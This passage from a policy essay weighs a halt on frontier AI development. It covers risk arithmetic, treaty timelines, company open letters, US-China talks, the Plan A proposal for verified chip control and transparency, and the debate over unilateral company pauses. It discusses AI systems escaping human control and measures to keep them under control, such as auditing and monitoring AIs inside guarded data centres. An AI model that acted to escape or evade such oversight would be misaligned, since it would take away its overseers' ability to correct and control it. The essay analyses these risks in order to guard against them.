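| **Risk removed** | **8.3 points** | **2.7 points** |
| Risk added by war, secret projects and dictatorship | 3 points | 3 points |
| Benefits lost | 2 points | 2 points |
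| **Result** | **Halt better by 3.3 points** | **Halt worse by 2.3 points** |

The halt does worse if superintelligence is 25 years away, because researchers will have had that time to reduce the danger. Someone who expects superintelligence that late could also favor a later halt, when there would be more advanced systems to study, though MIRI doubts that anyone would know when to stop.

With the other inputs unchanged, the arrival date decides the question only for people who put today's risk between about 24% and 75%. People above that range should want the halt in both cases, and people below it should reject it in both. This helps explain why MIRI can be unsure when superintelligence will arrive and still want to halt now.

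How much safety research reduces the risk matters just as much. If it reduced the risk by only 1% a year, the halt would remove 2.2 points of risk in the three-year case, less than the 3 points it adds. The halt would also increase the overall risk in that case if its chance of lasting fell below about 36%, or if it added 7 points instead of 3. Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers.

### Why the arithmetic is disputed

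The choice of what to count can affect the case for a halt as much as the inputs do. The example counts lives, while Bostrom counts years of life and assumes that superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths from ageing. With the same risk and the same 5% rate of safety progress, his model gives people an expected 856 years of life if superintelligence launches in three years, and 815 if it launches ten years later. By that measure, the halt is worse than launching in three years, even if it is certain to last and adds no danger.

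Bostrom leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet. He notes that including future generations can justify very long delays, because extinction would prevent all their lives. But counting them also makes some dangers of a halt much worse, because a permanent dictatorship or a permanent ban on advanced AI would affect them too.

Others think this kind of reasoning is dangerous. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, warns that people who focus on the far future might sacrifice the well-being of people today to prevent a "prophesied extinction event". If the stakes are large enough, even a tiny and poorly supported probability can seem to justify almost anything. The objection is strongest when the probability is a guess, as it is here, but assuming that the probability is zero also requires evidence.

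People may also care about things that a count of life-years misses. One objection in an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, is that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The reply was that this is true, and that life-years might be only one part of a fuller moral view. Bostrom says that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. When he allows for such caution, the best wait in his models is somewhat longer. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" under present circumstances.

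An average also hides who takes the risk and who benefits. Bostrom expects old and sick people to prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy people, who have more time to wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Company leaders who thought this way might launch a system too early for everyone else, even if they judged the danger correctly.

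Gan reports the 8% chance of catastrophe and the 13% loss to customers separately instead of converting them into one unit, so a legislature could decide how much danger it would accept before considering the losses from delay. People who agreed on every probability could still disagree about how much danger to accept.

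## Whether a halt could be agreed in the time available

Pause advocates reject disclosure rules partly because governments would act on the information too late. A halt could also come too late, because governments would have to negotiate it, pass laws, hire inspectors, find the world's AI chips and develop equipment to monitor them. If the shortest forecasts for transformative AI are right, they could finish in time only by starting with a rough temporary deal.

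### How long the steps would take

The United States and Russia took about a year to negotiate New START, a treaty limiting their nuclear weapons, and another ten months to bring it into force, even though they had been making such treaties for decades. The United States and China have never agreed to inspect each other's data centres.

Governments could control new chips fairly quickly, because few companies make them and governments already restrict their export. Chips already in use are harder to control. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of them through sales records and the large data centres that house most of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Equipment to monitor what the chips do would take one to two years to prepare. This is one of the easiest steps to speed up, because engineers could develop the equipment before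 anyone signs an agreement.

MIRI argues that a halt could start before every country has joined. The essential members are the United States, China and the countries that control parts of the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. Others could join later, in return for access to the members' computing power or under pressure from sanctions. This would shorten the negotiations, but the United States and China, the two hardest countries to persuade, would still have to agree at the start.

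The table assumes that governments start in January 2027 and negotiate at the pace of New START. The six-month figure for a stopgap is a guess.

| Approach | When the agreement could work |
|---|---|
| Negotiate first, then develop monitoring | November 2029 to November 2030 |
| Do both at once | November 2028 to January 2029 |
| Agree on a stopgap in six months and improve it later | July 2027, with poor monitoring |

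Only the stopgap could be in place before the end of 2027, by which time Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. Even doing both at once would take until after mid-2028, when Kokotajlo, in his April forecast, expects an automated coder. All three approaches would be complete before October 2032, when Metaculus forecasters expect a general AI system. The advocates' objection to slow legislation therefore also applies to a carefully negotiated halt.

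A stopgap deal has a precedent. In November 2013, Iran and six world powers reached an interim deal that froze parts of Iran's nuclear programme, then spent 20 months negotiating the full agreement. But Iran's nuclear sites already had international inspectors. Without new monitoring equipment, inspectors at an AI data centre could tell whether chips were switched off but would struggle to tell what running chips were computing. A deal rushed through before that equipment was ready would therefore have to shut down more computing power than a later one, or rely more on trust.

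### What the companies asked for

After the public learned of the Hugging Face attack, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. He notes that the employees asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, so people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is.

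That made it easier to get signatures, but it also means the letter doesn't show how many people inside the companies would support a halt. It is still good evidence that many of them are frightened and think no company can safely slow down alone. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* welcomes the letter but calls a pause button "wholly inadequate", because the companies would still be trying to build machines that replace human workers.

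In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. He proposed that independent safety reviewers work inside the companies, that democratic countries coordinate safety standards, and that governments eventually reach global agreements. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

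The companies have made the most progress on embedded evaluators, which they can arrange without a government. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that by December OpenAI was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluator, and Amodei had published a second essay with a five-part plan for legislation. A company can let evaluators in without falling behind its competitors, so doing so is weak evidence that it would accept a binding limit.

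Anthropic's lobbying also gives some reason for doubt. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, describes the bill as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. He did think Amodei's later response was better than the company's first explanations.

### Washington and the public

President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying he feared losing ground to China. He has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but added, "we have to watch it". An international halt would need American support, so his opposition is probably the biggest obstacle to one before his term ends in January 2029.

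Congress has considered somewhat stronger measures than disclosure. The original FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan wrote with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, included an emergency shutdown power and a licensing scheme for the very largest developers. But an official appointed by the Commerce Secretary would have enforced the bill. Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI #179 Part 2* that if this official did nothing, nobody else could step in, because the bill overrode state laws. The bill also didn't require companies to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level.

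In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said action couldn't wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a vastly smarter system. Her statement shows that a halt has open support in Congress, but not that the support is close to a majority.

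The public seems more worried than the President. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. It doesn't quote the poll question, and the wording matters. Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to stop it, and many people who would accept a halt in principle might object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres. A more useful poll would describe a specific agreement, including its drawbacks, and ask whether people supported it.

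### The talks with China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). A few days later, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The name may be misleading, because the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general.

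On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said a US-China dialogue on AI was established. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that, before leaving for China, he said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen.

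Trump and Xi met there, but it is unclear whether the dialogue held a formal session. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. VOA notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement, so neither country has published a commitment that the other could check.

So far the dialogue covers only disclosure between governments. It includes no limit on training, and Bessent didn't suggest one. It could still help with a halt later, since the staged version of MIRI's agreement also begins with transparency and confidence-building. A working incident channel would at least give the two governments some practice in telling each other about dangerous failures.

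### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a deal with China is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The proposal, called Plan A, is explicitly a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the world is on course for superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

The two governments start with a crude deal, made in a hurry after several frightening incidents. They take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move almost all of them into licensed data centres. Each country's auditors can inspect the other's centres, so neither has to trust the other's promises.

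Plan A would allow some progress. From the early 2030s, the governments would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities as fast as they think is safe. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI has reached roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. These systems would then work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres, while other AIs and humans monitor them. MIRI would not build such systems without a much better understanding of alignment.

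Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some text to Plan A, thinks moving too slowly would also be dangerous. Agreements decay over time. Russia suspended New START in 2023, for example, and the treaty expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms make hidden projects easier. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

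That estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given model falls by two-thirds each year, the hidden 1.5% could do after about four years what the country's entire stock could do at the start. If it halves each year, this would take about six years. A decade therefore leaves less room for error than it might seem, though matching the original total would not necessarily give the country a decisive advantage.

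### Transparency as part of a binding agreement

Under Plan A, the rules depend on "total research transparency". Anyone could see what an AI researcher sees, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay secret. If another company or country saw something it didn't like, the parties would discuss it and perhaps ban it.

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR researcher argues that with total transparency, outsiders could notice dangers they hadn't thought to ask about and see directly whether a company was breaking a rule. To assess the risk of AI systems escaping human control, METR had to send companies a list of questions, justify each one in advance and wait for answers that lawyers and publicity staff had checked. The companies could then redact what METR published. A friend of the researcher compared this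 to inspecting a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

Transparency would therefore do much more under Plan A than it does under SB 53. It would help governments decide what to forbid and then check that nobody was doing it. Disclosure and binding limits are only partly alternatives, because a limit that nobody can check relies almost entirely on voluntary compliance.

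As Planned Obsolescence notes, total transparency would nearly wipe out the value of companies' trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead. China might accept the deal for that reason, since a country that is behind gains from an enforced tie, but the United States would be less likely to agree. Plan A assumes that the American government makes wise choices, so it does not address the hardest political question.

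Openness would also spread better training methods to anyone with hidden chips. MIRI would restrict research on training methods for that reason. Plan A accepts more of this spread in return for knowing what everyone is doing, which makes sense only if governments can find almost all the chips.

A more limited version would rely on auditors who could see more than the public but less than a company's own staff. METR is developing methods for such audits. This version would cost companies less, but as Planned Obsolescence argues, it would give outsiders less reason to trust the systems.

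### Building the off switch first

As a fallback, MIRI proposes building the "off switch" before governments agree to use it, so that they would not have to start from nothing if a warning shot changed politicians' minds.

This would save the most time on monitoring equipment. The United States could also register chips and write emergency powers into law without waiting for China. Negotiation would be harder to prepare, although governments could draft the terms in advance. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Alexander suggests that governments agree on "red lines" that would trigger a pause and "green lines" that would let it end. According to a National University of Singapore commentary on Anthropic's idea of a pause, a pause without conditions for ending it only defers the problem. The green lines would partly answer that objection.

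The employees' letter is close to a request for an off switch, and its popularity suggests that preparation is much easier to support than a halt. Some of the same tools would also be useful for licensing, Plan A or a short pause. But people can support preparation for incompatible reasons. To avoid a stricter law now, an executive might support creating a way to pause AI development while expecting that it will never be used.

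If governments took until the end of 2028 to build the whole off-switch system, it would come too late for a dangerous model that appeared in 2027. It would be ready for a model that appeared in 2032, but it would help only if governments recognized the danger and were willing to act.

### Should a company stop on its own?

In "Against SURA", his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", Alexander argues that some campaigners are harming the world's chances if no deal is reached. Mowshowitz quotes him as defining SURA's supporters as people who believe that safety-minded companies must stop even if their rivals continue, that worried employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that a worried country should restrict AI on its own.

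Alexander prefers a mutual pause but doubts governments will agree to one. His backup, "Plan C", is for safety-minded companies to build as large a lead as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they would pause together and use their lead to make one system safe. They would release it at the last moment before less careful companies caught up. If the careful companies and employees had already left the field, the less careful companies would be ahead and nobody could carry out this plan.

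His argument depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Alexander thinks a very good version of Plan C would have at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it "extremely wild" to expect companies to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. If MIRI is right that alignment could take generations, Plan C has almost no chance of working, and the campaigners lose very little by undermining it.

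Mowshowitz accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that the world should prepare for the failure of a mutual pause. But he thinks Alexander misjudges the effect of the individual actions he criticizes. Plan C would suffer if every careful person quit, but one public resignation might frighten politicians and make the remaining companies more careful, which would help with or without a deal. Mowshowitz also rejects the idea that building something that might kill everyone is fine because someone else would build it anyway.

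Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic supports Mowshowitz's view. His posts accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. But the tenth resignation would probably attract much less attention than the first, and the companies would keep losing careful staff. So Mowshowitz may be right about a few resignations, while Alexander may be right about hundreds.

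Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a safer way for a company to pause first. It would stop training more capable models, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if others didn't follow. As a rough guide, in Gan's two-country model a leader that pauses when it is six months ahead still has about 60% of its lead after three months, even if its rival never slows down. A short trial would therefore give up much less of the lead than stopping for good. The harder part, as Irving recognizes, would be judging from ambiguous evidence whether rivals were really pausing.

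Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that it amounts to openly racing for dominance, because everyone involved thinks they are the good guys. He favours principles that would make the world better if everyone followed them. Plan C fails that test, because if every company raced to stay ahead of less trustworthy ones, the result would be the race that everyone is worried about.

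Alexander replied that he wants a mutual pause first and a pause among the careful companies second, but wouldn't ask one side to surrender if both failed. He compared this to supporting Ukraine's army while opposing war. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, answers that a company deserves the same condemnation as its competitor if it joins a race to build a doomsday device on the grounds that its staff are more upstanding. The analogies differ mainly in whether the careful company makes the world safer or adds another dangerous project.

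In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, Alexander has since suggested an option between quitting and carrying on as usual. He argues that a dozen top researchers could force a company to negotiate because they are so hard to replace. Employees at rival companies might also jointly refuse to do dangerous work, with less risk under competition law than their executives would face. This could slow the race without waiting for Congress, but the limit would not last if the researchers changed their minds or AI made them replaceable.

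### Two meanings of "adequate"

When pause advocates say that only a halt is adequate, they may mean that nothing weaker would prevent a catastrophe, or that a halt is the best thing to campaign for. A measure that would be sufficient could still be a poor use of a campaigner's time if governments almost certainly won't adopt it. A disclosure law might be the best thing anyone can pass this year and still leave most of the danger in place.

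Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% and a halt would cut it by four-fifths, or 32 percentage points. Suppose also that a campaigner could instead raise the chance of passing a package of audits, better incident reporting and emergency powers by 30 percentage points. The table shows how much the same effort would have to raise the chance of a halt to reduce the risk by as much. The calculation ignores the dangers of a halt itself.

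| Share of the risk the package would remove | Average benefit of campaigning for it | Increase needed in the chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 points | About 0.4 percentage points |
| 10% | 1.2 points | About 4 percentage points |
| 50% | 6 points | About 19 percentage points |

ControlAI estimates that it would have a 10% chance of winning a ban with $50 million a year. If that chance were due entirely to the campaign, it would be high enough in the top two rows but not in the bottom row. It can therefore be rational to demand a halt that will probably never happen if you think weaker rules are nearly useless. Someone who thinks audits and emergency powers could halve the danger should usually campaign for those first, even if only a halt would remove nearly all of it.

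Campaigns also affect each other. A demand for a halt might help audits pass by making them look moderate, or it might convince legislators that all safety advocates want to shut the industry down. Legislators have more freedom than a small campaign group because they can pass the package and also pay engineers to develop the equipment a halt would need.
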